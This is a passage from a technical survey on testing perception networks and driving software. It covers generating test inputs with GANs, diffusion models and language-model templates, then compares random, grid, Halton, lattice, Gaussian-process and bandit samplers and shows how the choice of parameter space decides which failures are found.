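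Some generative models need no seed. A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, has a generator that turns random numbers into pictures, and a conditional GAN also takes a class label as an input. Its generation function is $g(z, k)$, where $z$ is the latent vector and $k$ is the intended label, which is correct if the generator produces a picture of the intended class. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched such spaces by repeatedly recombining and mutating the vectors that confused a classifier most. They used vectors of 100 numbers to generate digits and vectors of 80 to generate small colour pictures of objects. With the better of two scoring rules, 35 per cent of the 1.5 million generated digits were successful attacks. They also counted a picture as a successful attack if the classifier found two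 labels almost equally likely, so the share of mislabelled digits may be lower. For the objects, the success rate reached 75 per cent. The search kept any picture that confused the classifier, which would include badly drawn digits.

How testers move through the latent space also affects picture quality. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared two ways of keeping a GAN's codes within bounds. Mixing the codes of two pictures, with a binary search for the right proportion, exposed more faults than random truncation of the codes and produced pictures that were more valid and more varied.

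None of these latent spaces has an axis for distance or weather. After a failure, the tester knows the code, and for LATTE also the seed, the anchor and the number of steps, but no function $\alpha$ converts these to metres. The tester can look at the failing pictures and guess what they have in common. This is a severe drawback for the emergency brake, because the tester cannot run the braking simulation on a latent vector. A latent search is better suited to examining a classifier by itself.

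### Editing pictures with written instructions

Text-guided diffusion models let people control the generated picture in terms they understand. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture, guided by a written prompt. In *inpainting*, the model redraws only part of a picture.

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, did the reverse of compositing. They kept the pixels of a car, a lorry or a drone and used inpainting to replace everything around it with, for example, fog, snow or glaring sun. The label stays correct because the object is untouched, but some pictures had uneven road markings or unnatural objects. To make failures more likely, they also adjusted the noise in the direction that raised the detector's error. Only 6.58 per cent of the pictures caused a detection failure, which matches 5 of the 76 car pictures that they analysed.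 With so few failures, the percentage is very uncertain. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a related method that tunes a small steering network separately for each test and found 20 to 100 per cent more relevant failures than competing methods in a similar time.

Adjusting the noise makes failures easier to find but harder to describe. The noise consists of thousands of unnamed numbers, so a failure in "fog" may be due more to the particular noise than to the fog.

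*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines diffusion with a simulator to keep the link to the system. The simulator draws the view from the car and marks which pixels are road. The diffusion model repaints the rest, for example as a coastal area or a European city, and the driving software receives the repainted view. The software's steering commands go back to the simulator, which moves the car, so the tester knows where the car was throughout and whether it left the road. Because diffusion takes seconds per picture and successive frames may not match, Baresi and colleagues trained a faster network to imitate the repainting.

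In 108 simulated drives with four lane-keeping systems, this method exposed 600 failures, 20 times as many as the simulator's built-in conditions had. The drives took only 2 per cent longer. However, the method changes only what the camera records. A simulated snowy road has the same grip as a dry one, so the method can show that the software handles images of snow incorrectly, but not whether the car would stop on snow.

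### SeFaR

In SeFaR, Mozumder and colleagues use a diffusion model to redraw one feature at a time in pictures that a network handles correctly. The features must be ones that should make no difference to the requirement, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and a person who knows the field arranges them in trees:

```
VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)
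```

A tree replaces the cube, and a path such as VehicleInFront, Color, Green replaces a point. The word `or` allows any combination of the listed features, and `xor` allows at most one. The underscore allows unlisted features.

Each round has three stages. First, SeFaR selects features, starting with the most general ones at the top of the trees. Second, an image-editing model changes the selected feature in each picture, with a prompt to leave everything else alone, and SeFaR collects the edited pictures on which the network breaks the requirement. Third, a model that answers questions about pictures compares each of these with its original and lists the changes, including those outside the tree if the tree has an underscore. Another model groups descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "Dark Blue". The most common groups become the features for the next round, which is how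 teal entered the search.

A weakness of the third stage is that SeFaR's algorithm looks only at failing pictures. If the editor often paints cars blue, blue will be common among the failures even if it is harmless. The next round checks for this by making pictures with that change alone and counting how many fail. Mozumder and colleagues report that the "blue" group covered 69 per cent of the picture pairs, but when they tested blue by itself, only 11.3 per cent of the pictures failed.

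SeFaR was applied to a driving network, a campus rover at a NASA research centre that must recognise traffic cones and pedestrians, and a network that finds big rocks in pictures from Mars rovers. The paper describes the driving data as real-world pictures, but the experiments used data from CARLA, a driving simulator. A generative model trained for each requirement supplied the starting pictures. Each test began with 100 pictures, and ten edited versions were made of each.

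| Requirement | What the editor changed | Edited pictures that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle colour to green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle colour to blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle type to truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle to a green truck | 25.5% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
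| | Whole background | 90.3% |
| Label big rocks on Mars | Weather to dust storm | 2.4% |

Mozumder and colleagues found that 16.3 per cent of the tests failed on average, after setting aside the combinations of requirement and feature tree that had produced no failures at the top level.

The effects are not additive. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general, whereas lighting and a traffic light pole together caused more than either did alone. Repainting the whole background made the network fail nine times out of ten in the leftmost lane, far more often than any named feature did. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that combinations of features may explain the difference. Alternatively, the network, which learned from simulator pictures, may be reacting to the different look of pictures from the editing model. That look can't be the whole explanation, because repainting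 the background caused no failures for four other driving requirements. A useful control would be to have the editing model redraw each picture without changing any feature, much as VLTest does with its reconstructed seeds.

The label in SeFaR relies on the edit leaving the "if" part of the requirement true. The search assumes this, and a separate check afterwards found that it held for 93.4 per cent of the pictures on average. A failure can be traced to a description, such as a green vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane, which is much more informative than a latent vector. But the description doesn't include speed or exact distance, so a tester who wants to know whether the car would crash has to rebuild the scene in a simulator.

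### Templates for language models

The same approach works when the input is text. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests in-car assistants that recommend places to drive to. Each test starts as a list of features, such as a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4, a polite tone and no disturbance. Other features make the request vague or slangy, or imitate speech recognition errors by dropping words or replacing them with similar-sounding ones.

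STELLAR turns the features into numbers so that a search program can vary them. Ratings have an order, so with the options 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 0.25. Kinds of venue have no order, so they get index numbers. Rules then remove combinations that make no sense, such as a type of food in a request for a car repair shop. STELLAR puts the remaining features into a *template*, a prompt with gaps, and a language model uses the filled template to write a request such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

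The 13 features allow 11,664,000 combinations. Running them all at five seconds per test would take nearly two years, so STELLAR searches among them. It found failures in 24 to 39 per cent of its navigation tests, depending on the language model inside the assistant. These rates are a poor estimate of how often drivers would meet a failure, because the search concentrates on requests that go wrong.

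The features also supply most of the label. If the request was for Italian food and the assistant returns a record for a Chinese restaurant, a program can detect the mismatch by comparing the two entries, without interpreting any prose. The wording of the reply is harder to grade. Sorokin and colleagues use another language model for this, and its verdicts agreed only moderately well with those of people (an F-score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect). The template can also produce an invalid test, because a deliberately vague request may no longer make clear what the driver wants. Two experts who reviewed 50 generated requests judged 93.5 per cent of them valid on average.

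A language model may also write a different sentence from the same features each time, just as an image editor may paint a different green car. Strictly speaking, $\gamma$ is then a function of two things, the point $a$ and the random choices $r$ that the generator makes:

$$x = \gamma(a, r).$$

One passed test at a point therefore doesn't show that every request with those features would pass, so the tester has to generate several sentences from the same point. A tester who stores only the features may also be unable to reproduce a failure. Storing the sentence itself solves this problem.

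Errors are easy to trace back here because the features already describe what the user wants from the system. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) applied the same generation step to an assistant that controls a car's heating, lights and windows. They mainly had to change the list of features, the template and the method for grading replies.

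## How are the sample points chosen?

The generation function turns each point of the parameter space into an input, and the tester has to decide which points to try. Some methods fix all the points in advance and aim to leave no large part of the space untested. Adaptive methods use the results so far to pick the next point. They usually find more failures for the same number of tests, but many of those failures may be nearly identical.

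### Random points

The simplest method draws each coordinate at random, with every value in its range equally likely. Suppose the misclassified points fill a fraction $p$ of the parameter space. A single random point misses them with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one of $n$ points hits them is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.01, then 300 points give a 95 per cent chance of a hit. In general a 95 per cent chance takes about $3/p$ points, so a failure set one tenth the size needs about 3,000. (The value of $p$ depends partly on how the tester scales each axis, and the same formula limits what a search without failures can prove.)

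The main attraction of random sampling is that the formula does not include the number of parameters or the shape of the failure set. Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, similarly observes that when random sampling is used to estimate averages, it does not lose accuracy as dimensions are added, or gain any when the dimension is low or the function is smooth.

Random sampling is slow to find rare failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) wanted 1,000 failures of a simulated lunar lander that missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. They needed 2 billion random simulations, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core.

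### Grids

A grid with $r$ values for each of $s$ parameters has $r^s$ points, so every added parameter multiplies the cost by $r$.

Grids also waste points by repeating the same few values of each parameter. With ten values for each of three parameters, the 1,000 pictures have only ten different levels of brightness. Suppose these are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, and the network fails whenever the brightness lies between 0.26 and 0.34. The grid then misses every failure, though failures fill 8 per cent of the cube. A thousand random points would have a thousand different levels of brightness, and about 80 of them would fall in that band.

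Some parameters, such as the type of vehicle, have only a few possible values. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, a framework for testing self-driving software in simulation, treat these separately. They ask only that the tests include every combination of values for any $k$ of the parameters. For $N$ parameters with two values each,

$$2^k(k \ln N - \ln \delta)$$

random tests achieve this with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ten parameters, 80 random tests have at least a 95 per cent chance of covering every combination of any three, whereas a full grid takes 1,024. A failure that depends on four parameters at once could still escape.

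### Discrepancy, Halton points and lattices

Random points avoid the problem of repeated values, but they form clumps and leave gaps. *Discrepancy* measures this unevenness. For a set $P$ of $m$ points in the unit cube, it is

$$D(P) = \sup_B \left| \frac{\#(P \cap B)}{m} - \mathrm{vol}(B) \right|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If a box fills 20 per cent of the cube but holds 26 of 100 points, the two shares differ by 0.06, and the discrepancy is the largest such difference for any box. A grid does badly by this measure. In the 1,000-point grid, a very thin box around one level of brightness has almost no volume but holds 100 points, so the discrepancy is at least 0.1. For a grid of $n$ points in $s$ dimensions, Owen gives the general bound $n^{-1/s}$, which falls very slowly when $s$ is large.

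A low-discrepancy sequence is a sequence of points that keeps this number small. The *Halton sequence* is easy to construct by hand. It uses a different prime number for each parameter, usually 2, 3, 5 and so on. To get coordinate $j$ of point $i$, we write $i$ in the base of the $j$-th prime, reverse its digits and put them after the radix point.

| $i$ | In base 2 | Reversed | First coordinate | In base 3 | Reversed | Second coordinate |
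|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 3/4 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 1/8 | 11 | 0.11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 5/8 | 12 | 0.21 | 7/9 |

For example, 5 is 12 in base 3, and its reversal 0.21 means $2/3 + 1/9 = 7/9$.

The last digit of $i$ changes at every step, and reversing the digits makes it the most significant digit of the coordinate. Successive points therefore land in different parts of the range, and later points fill the gaps between earlier ones. Owen notes that in a square divided into 8 columns and 9 rows, each of the 72 cells contains exactly one of any 72 consecutive Halton points in bases 2 and 3.

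A *lattice* is a sheared version of a grid. Dreossi and colleagues use the formula

$$\left(\frac{i}{m},\ \{i\alpha_1\},\ \ldots,\ \{i\alpha_{n-1}\}\right)$$

for point $i$ out of $m$ in $n$ dimensions, where the $\alpha$'s are irrational numbers and the curly braces mean "keep only the part after the decimal point". With $m = 1000$, $\alpha_1 = \sqrt 2$ and $\alpha_2 = \sqrt 3$, the third point is about (0.003, 0.243, 0.196).

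A tester can stop a Halton sequence at any time and still have fairly even coverage. With this lattice, the tester must choose $m$ beforehand. The first coordinate increases steadily from 0 to 1, so a tester who takes the points in order and stops halfway will have tested only half of that coordinate's range.

### When does even spacing help?

Even spacing helps most when there are few parameters and the failures fill a region of reasonable size. *Dispersion*, the volume of the largest box that contains no test point, is a more direct measure here than discrepancy, because the test points are certain to hit any box-shaped failure region larger than this. *A lower bound for the dispersion on the torus* (2015) observes that if the cube is cut into $n+1$ equal slices, at least one contains none of the $n$ points, so the dispersion is at least $1/(n+1)$. According to *On the size of the largest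 empty box amidst a point set* (2015), well-known low-discrepancy sequences come within a constant factor of this limit when the number of dimensions is fixed.

Majumdar and colleagues compared random and Halton points on a simulated car whose neural network turned camera images into steering and throttle commands. In each test, a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. The tests varied the pedestrian's speed, from 2 to 10 metres per second, and the car's distance when the pedestrian set off, from 30 to 60 metres. In the training data, all pedestrians had walked at 1 metre per second. They ran 100 tests with each method. The largest box containing no test points filled 9.2 per cent of the parameter space with random sampling and 4.1 per cent with Halton sampling. Random sampling found 7 collisions and Halton sampling found 10.

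A difference of three collisions in 100 tests could easily be due to chance. The difference in dispersion is real, but it matters less than it may appear to, because 100 random points miss any particular box that fills 4.1 per cent of the space only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Halton points remove that risk for boxes of this size but do little for much smaller ones.

An even spread is also useful for comparing conditions. In a second experiment, Majumdar and colleagues varied five parameters at once and tested how the car followed another vehicle. The car collided only in the lighter half of the fog range, and 15 of the 16 tests in which it barely moved fell in the denser half. A single set of 100 tests was enough to show this and to compare lane numbers, speeds and colours.

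A tester can also use low-discrepancy points to estimate the share of the space that fails. Owen compared randomised versions of these points with ordinary random points on several engineering formulas, using 10,240 points in total for each. The randomised low-discrepancy points reduced the variance of the estimated average by a factor of 2 million for an electrical circuit but only 3.4 for a robot arm. Misclassification is a harder case because the result jumps from right to wrong at the edge of the failure set. The classical error bound multiplies the discrepancy by a measure of how much the function varies, and that measure is generally infinite unless the edges run parallel to the axes. A tester can still measure the error by adding the same random shift to every point, wrapping round at the edges of the cube, and repeating the estimate with several shifts.

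Even spacing works less well with many parameters. The seventh and eighth coordinates of a Halton sequence use bases 17 and 19. The numbers 1 to 16 are single digits in both bases, so the first 16 points have coordinates $i/17$ and $i/19$ and lie on a straight line. If these coordinates stand for fog and rain, the first 16 pictures never show thick fog with light rain. *Low discrepancy sequences* (2015) uses this pair to show the problem. The problem gets worse with larger primes. *An improved Halton sequence for implementation in quasi-Monte Carlo methods* (2024) illustrates this with the 26th and 27th coordinates, which use bases 101 and 103. By the same arithmetic, their first 100 points lie on one line.

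Shuffling the digits by a fixed rule breaks up these lines. Owen also advises giving the inputs that matter most the first coordinates, which are the most evenly spread. As a default, he instead suggests scrambled Sobol' points, which come in powers of two. Drawing 1,000 of them can be much worse than drawing 1,024, and skipping points can also do harm.

The region of interest is often not a box. For the simplified emergency brake, the region of uncertainty is a patch with a curved side that covers under 6 per cent of all speeds and distances. If a tester spread simulations evenly over all speeds and distances, about 17 out of 18 would fall outside the patch and be wasted. Sampling only from a tight box around the patch would waste about one in six.

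### Mapping the results with a surrogate

The tester has to guess what the network does between the sample points, however evenly they are spaced. A *surrogate* lets the tester do this systematically. In 2017, Dreossi and colleagues built a simple function $\tilde f$ that predicts the network's label directly from a point in the parameter space, without generating a picture.

1. Sample some points, run the network on their pictures and store the labels.
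2. Interpolate between the stored points to get $\tilde f$.
3. Draw fresh points and count how often $\tilde f$ and the network disagree.
4. If they disagree on more than a chosen share $\epsilon$ of the fresh points, go back to step 1 and add more samples.

Suppose the network misses a car at distance 0.2 (output 0) and detects it at 0.4 (output 1). Linear interpolation gives an output of 0.25 at distance 0.25, which rounds to 0, a miss. The loop is not guaranteed to stop, though Dreossi and colleagues report that it always did in practice.

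They used it to map AlexNet and Inception-v3, another network of that period, from 1,000 lattice points in the highway cube, and then checked each surrogate on 300 random points. The surrogate disagreed with the network on 26 pictures (0.0867) for AlexNet and 52 (0.1733) for Inception-v3. These figures measure how well the surrogates imitate the networks, not how often the networks are wrong. Inception-v3 labelled more of the road pictures correctly than AlexNet did, although its surrogate was less accurate. Isolated mistakes may be part of the reason, because a function that interpolates between neighbours cannot predict a mistake surrounded by correct answers.

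The maps were still useful. At a brightness of 0.2, AlexNet's surrogate marked the band just left of the road's centre as misclassified, and Dreossi and colleagues used this to pick the dark picture they tried in the braking simulation. But a low disagreement rate is not enough to make a map trustworthy. If a network misses 5 per cent of cars, a surrogate that always predicts "detected" disagrees with it only 5 per cent of the time but finds no failures. The tester should set $\epsilon$ well below the failure rate of interest, or check the surrogate separately on pictures that the network gets wrong.

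In their companion study of SqueezeDet and YOLO, Dreossi and colleagues did not use interpolation. They generated 1,000 pictures from Halton points and plotted each car's position on the road, along with the detector's confidence and the accuracy of its box. The plots revealed a blind spot in each detector and showed that YOLO's confidence and accuracy both fell as the car moved farther away. Dreossi and colleagues said that a proper comparison of the detectors would need many more combinations of cars and backgrounds.

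Dreossi and colleagues sampled the cow detector's three parameters with both a grid and a Halton sequence. Both methods found the same cluster of mistakes. Only one also found an isolated mistake elsewhere, but a single extra picture is very little evidence about which method is better.

### Searching with a Gaussian process

A search can also use a surrogate to choose where to test next. This saves a lot of time when an image generator takes seconds per picture. A *Gaussian process* works well here because it predicts a score at each untested point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

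The tester first chooses a *kernel* $k(u,u')$, which says how closely the scores at two points should agree. It is large for neighbouring points and near zero for distant ones. After $t$ tests at points $u_1, \ldots, u_t$ with scores $y_t$, the prediction at a new point $u$ has mean and variance

$$\mu_t(u) = k_t(u)\,(K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(u) = k(u,u) - k_t(u)\,(K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_t(u)^{\top}.$$

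Here $k_t(u)$ lists the kernel values between $u$ and the tested points, $K_t$ holds the kernel values among the tested points, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of any noise in the scores. The formulas assume an average score of zero, so the tester subtracts the expected average first and adds it back afterwards.

Since a low score means that the network is close to missing the car, the next test goes to the point with the smallest *lower confidence bound*:

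$$u_t = \arg\min_u\ \mu_{t-1}(u) - \beta_t^{1/2}\,\sigma_{t-1}(u).$$

A larger $\beta_t$ sends the search to less familiar places, and a smaller one keeps it near known weak spots.

In a simple example, the only parameter is the car's sideways position, and the score is the detector's confidence. The tester expects a confidence of about 0.7, give or take 0.2, uses the kernel $0.04\,e^{-(u-u')^2/0.08}$, and assumes no noise. The first two tests gave confidences of 0.9 at position 0.2 and 0.5 at position 0.6. With $\beta^{1/2} = 2$, five candidates for the third test compare as follows.

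| Position | Predicted confidence | Uncertainty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.838 | 0.158 | 0.521 |
| 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.119 | 0.463 |
| 0.7 | 0.506 | 0.093 | 0.320 |
| 0.8 | 0.562 | 0.158 | **0.246** |
| 1.0 | 0.669 | 0.198 | 0.273 |

The lowest predicted confidence is at 0.7, next to the known weak spot, but the prediction there is fairly certain, so the rule picks 0.8, where the confidence is probably low and could be much lower. The tester generates that picture, adds its score to the list and repeats the calculation.

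*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) introduced the version of this rule that looks for the highest score instead of the lowest. de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, studied scores without noise, such as those from a network that always gives the same picture the same score. They proved that, under some conditions on the function, the search approaches the best point exponentially fast, though more slowly in higher dimensions. With noisy scores, the proven rate is only about $1/\sqrt t$. Scores are noisy if, for example, an image generator draws a different car each time from the same point.

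That proof concerns finding the single worst point, whereas a tester usually wants to find all the kinds of failure. The method also needs a graded score, because "right" or "wrong" alone doesn't show how close a point is to failure. Dreossi and colleagues proposed the rule for testing detectors, but they used Halton points to produce their published maps, so the maps don't show how well the rule works.

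### Cross-entropy and bandit samplers

Other adaptive methods adjust the sampling probabilities instead of predicting scores. The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of points from a probability distribution, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, refits the distribution to those, and draws again. The version in VerifAI divides each parameter's range into equal buckets and gradually raises the probability of sampling from buckets that produce failures.

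Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a sampler that keeps returning to neglected buckets. Its name comes from the *multi-armed bandit*, a gambler's problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each parameter, the sampler picks the bucket $j$ with the largest value of

$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}},$$

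where $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, $T_j$ is the number of tests there and $t$ is the number of tests overall. Suppose that after 100 tests, one bucket has 20 failures in 40 tests and another has 1 in 5. Their values are $0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98$ and $0.2 + 1.36 = 1.56$. The sampler goes to the second bucket, because five tests say little about it.

Viswanadha and colleagues compared the samplers on seven driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator, running each for 30 minutes with five simulations in parallel. A test failed if the centres of the tested car and another vehicle came within 5 metres of each other. The bandit sampler found more failures than Halton points and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but its failures looked more varied than those of cross-entropy in plots of the sampled points. The researchers did not measure variety, so the result supports the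 bandit sampler but does not show how large its advantage is.

Both samplers treat each parameter separately, which can make them inefficient. Suppose a network fails when the car is near and the picture is dark, and also when the car is far and the picture is bright. The buckets for near, far, dark and bright would all look promising, but if a sampler chose distance and brightness independently, about half its tests would be combinations that cause no failure, such as a near car in a bright picture. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest, as future work, analysing how the parameters vary together.

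A further experiment shows how much these methods depend on intermediate results. The tested car approached a junction with other vehicles and had five requirements, each to stay 5 metres from a different vehicle. When only a violation of all five counted as a failure, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures. The bandit sampler could build on violations of one or two requirements, and it found violations of all five with parallel simulations and an order of priority among the requirements.

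### Why an adaptive search can miss whole clusters

Suppose a cube contains two separate clusters of failures, each filling 1 per cent of it. With 300 random points, the tester has about a 90 per cent chance of hitting both. Now suppose the search starts with 50 random points and places the other 250 around the first failure it finds. The 50 random points have only about a 15 per cent chance of hitting both clusters. This search may well find 200 failures where random sampling would find six, and still miss the second cluster.

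Delecki and colleagues show the same effect in a small example. Two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$ follow a normal distribution, and the system fails when $|x_0| \geq 3$ and $x_1 \geq 3$. This gives two equally likely failure regions, in the upper left and upper right corners of a plot. The robustness value is $3 - \min(|x_0|, x_1)$. A search that reaches one corner by lowering this value gets stuck there, because to reach the other corner it would have to cross the middle, where the value rises back to 3.

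To measure how much a search misses, the researchers collected 1,000 failures by brute force for each of five problems and counted how many were close to a failure the search had generated. On the lunar lander problem, *adaptive stress testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures, produced a failure in 91 per cent of its runs but covered only 3 per cent of the known failures. The cross-entropy method found no failures on that problem. In the two-corner example, it covered less than half of the failures, even though its distribution had two components, one for each corner.

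Their own method trains a diffusion model on the runs that came closest to failure, generates new runs and repeats the process, keeping the useful earlier runs. On the lander, 67 per cent of the generated runs failed, and the runs covered 88 per cent of the known failures. The budget was 100,000 simulations, which is realistic for a lander but not for every system. Each driving simulation in ScenicRules took Chang and colleagues about 20 seconds, so 100,000 run one after another would take about 23 days.

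A tester without a brute-force sample can repeat the search with a larger budget and see whether new clusters appear. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) proposes such a check for neural samplers, and also looks at how much of the result comes from clusters that the search reached only once. New clusters are good evidence that the first search missed some, but agreement between the two searches is much weaker evidence that none were missed. In one case, the small and large searches gave the same answer even though neither had visited half of the clusters.

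Failure counts can mislead when testers compare samplers. When Majumdar and colleagues added a local search to their pedestrian test, they used 85 Halton points and then ran 15 tests near the five most severe results. The number of collisions rose from 10 to 20. At the earlier rate, the 85 points would account for eight or nine of these, so most of the extra collisions probably came from small changes to situations already known to be bad. The local search was still somewhat useful, because it raised the highest collision speed from 11.3 to 11.9 metres per second. The largest empty box stayed almost the same size, at 4.3 per cent, because most of the tests still used evenly spaced points.

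In their account of VerifAI, Dreossi and colleagues recommend samplers that don't use feedback when the goal is varied examples, and adaptive samplers when the goal is many similar ones. To find unknown failures, it is sensible to use most of the tests to cover the region evenly and then search around the worst results, as Majumdar and colleagues did. Starting several local searches far apart would also help.

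### Samplers in current use

Most current tools for whole systems are adaptive. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the entries in a 2025 falsification contest. Their methods included surrogates, Bayesian optimisation (which includes the Gaussian-process search) and simulated annealing, a random walk that sometimes accepts a worse point to avoid getting stuck. Uniform random sampling was the baseline. One entry, ForeSee, dealt with requirements that combine quantities of very different sizes. For example, if a robustness value is the smaller of an engine-speed margin in the thousands and a distance margin in single metres, the search responds only to the distance margin.

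Adaptive search also has trouble with parameters that jump between a few values. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a surrogate's gradient to steer a diffusion model towards failures. On a benchmark with gear changes, the gradient carried no information, and the method fell back on unguided sampling.

In ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues used the bandit sampler to test two driving programs on 200 common scenarios and 27 based on near-accidents, with 30 samples for each. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 76.6 and 99.3 per cent of the samples broke at least one rule. These were violations by the whole driving program, not misclassified pictures, and some rules were as minor as keeping to a lane. Thirty samples also give the sampler little to learn from, because it has to try every bucket once before it can use any results. With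 ten buckets for each parameter, that would take a third of the samples. Chang and colleagues did not test random points on the same scenarios, so the high failure rates may be due more to the strict rules and weak driving programs than to the sampler.

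## Why does the choice of parameters change which failures are found?

Every sampler picks its points from the parameter space, so its results depend on how the tester set up that space. Two testers using the same network, road, sampler and number of pictures can still find different failures. One may have left out a quantity that matters, or given it a range or scale that puts few points where the network fails. In some parameter spaces, many settings produce the same picture, or similar road situations lie far apart.

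### Quantities that nobody varies

If $F$ is the set of all misclassified inputs, a search can reach only those that the generation function can produce:

$$F \cap \gamma(A).$$

Any other failure is as far out of reach after a million pictures as after ten.

It is hard to know in advance which parameters matter. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera on the wing, and a controller steers the aircraft along the centreline. The tests ran in the flight simulator X-Plane and varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Under a clear sky, TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm, even though the runway was bright and clear then and TaxiNet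 did very well at noon, when it was brightest. From the pictures, the researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations in its performance disappeared.

The shadow's appearance in the images depended on two parameters, the time of day and the clouds, but the shadow was not a parameter itself. The search had to vary both to expose the pattern, because the shadow is outside the frame at noon and much fainter under cloud. Fixing the clouds would also have distorted the results for the time of day. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, while at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky.

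Fremont and colleagues originally included parameters for a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped them after experiments showed a negligible effect. This is a sensible way to keep the space small, but the finding applies to the network they tested, and a retrained network might react to tyre marks.

Studies across a whole field can leave out the same parameters. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies and sorted their parameters into five layers: the road, the signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, the objects and their movements, and the weather and light. Only one study varied the position of traffic signs, and none varied the temporary changes. Roadworks in the middle of a motorway could make a car misjudge its position because the road would not match its stored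 map.

A tester can't add every possible parameter. Giving another car in the scene a new acceleration and steering angle ten times a second for 30 seconds adds 600 parameters. Setting only the car's starting place and speed adds two or three, but then the search will never find a failure that requires the car to brake suddenly. Zhong and colleagues found no consensus on where to settle between these extremes.

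### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

In the braking study, the band from 30 to 60 metres, where the camera matters, takes up only 15 per cent of the cube's distance axis. This is a calculation from three distances that Dreossi and colleagues report together with their values on the axis. Each distance is 200 times its value, so the axis is 200 metres long:

$$\frac{40}{0.2} = \frac{45}{0.225} = \frac{56}{0.28} = 200, \qquad \frac{60-30}{200} = 0.15.$$

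An axis from 30 to 60 metres would have put nearly seven times as many points in the band.

The wide axis also makes the surrogate's map coarse. With 1000 points in a cube, neighbouring points are roughly a tenth of an edge apart, which is 20 metres on this axis, and the whole band is only about 30 metres wide. The collisions the researchers found at 40, 45 and 56 metres are real failures in the simulation, but such a map could easily miss a change in the network's behaviour between, say, 35 and 45 metres.

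A range that is too narrow does more damage, because the search cannot find failures outside it. Fremont and colleagues started the aircraft anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway and found that TaxiNet steered it off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where another runway crosses and obscures the markings. A search over the first 1,000 metres would have missed this. TaxiNet also failed consistently in the early morning, which a range of 9 am to 5 pm would have missed. Their own range, 6 am to 6 pm, roughly covers daylight but leaves out the night.

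### The same range on a different scale

Two testers may agree on the quantity and its range and still sample it differently. Suppose both want pictures of a car 10 to 60 metres away. One uses a simulator and picks distances evenly in metres. The other pastes a cut-out car onto a photograph and slides it towards the vanishing point in even steps. Because of perspective, this samples evenly in $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance. If the two methods draw the car equally well, both testers can produce the same pictures.

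To compare them, write $u = T(d)$ for the second tester's coordinate, where $T$ only ever rises or only ever falls. A short stretch of road of length $\Delta d$ corresponds to a stretch of length $|T'(d)|\,\Delta d$ on the new axis. The two stretches contain the same situations and must have the same probability:

$$p_d(d)\,\Delta d = p_u(T(d))\,|T'(d)|\,\Delta d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_d(d) = p_u(T(d))\,|T'(d)|.$$

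With $T(d) = 1/d$, the new axis runs from 1/60 to 1/10 and has length 1/12, so an even spread has density 12 everywhere on it. The derivative has size $1/d^2$, which gives

$$p_d(d) = \frac{12}{d^2}.$$

The first tester's sampling density is 1/50 at every distance. The second tester samples six times as densely as the first at 10 metres and a sixth as densely at 60 metres.

Now suppose that the network misses the car whenever it is between 58 and 60 metres away.

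| | Even in distance | Even in inverse distance |
|---|---|---|
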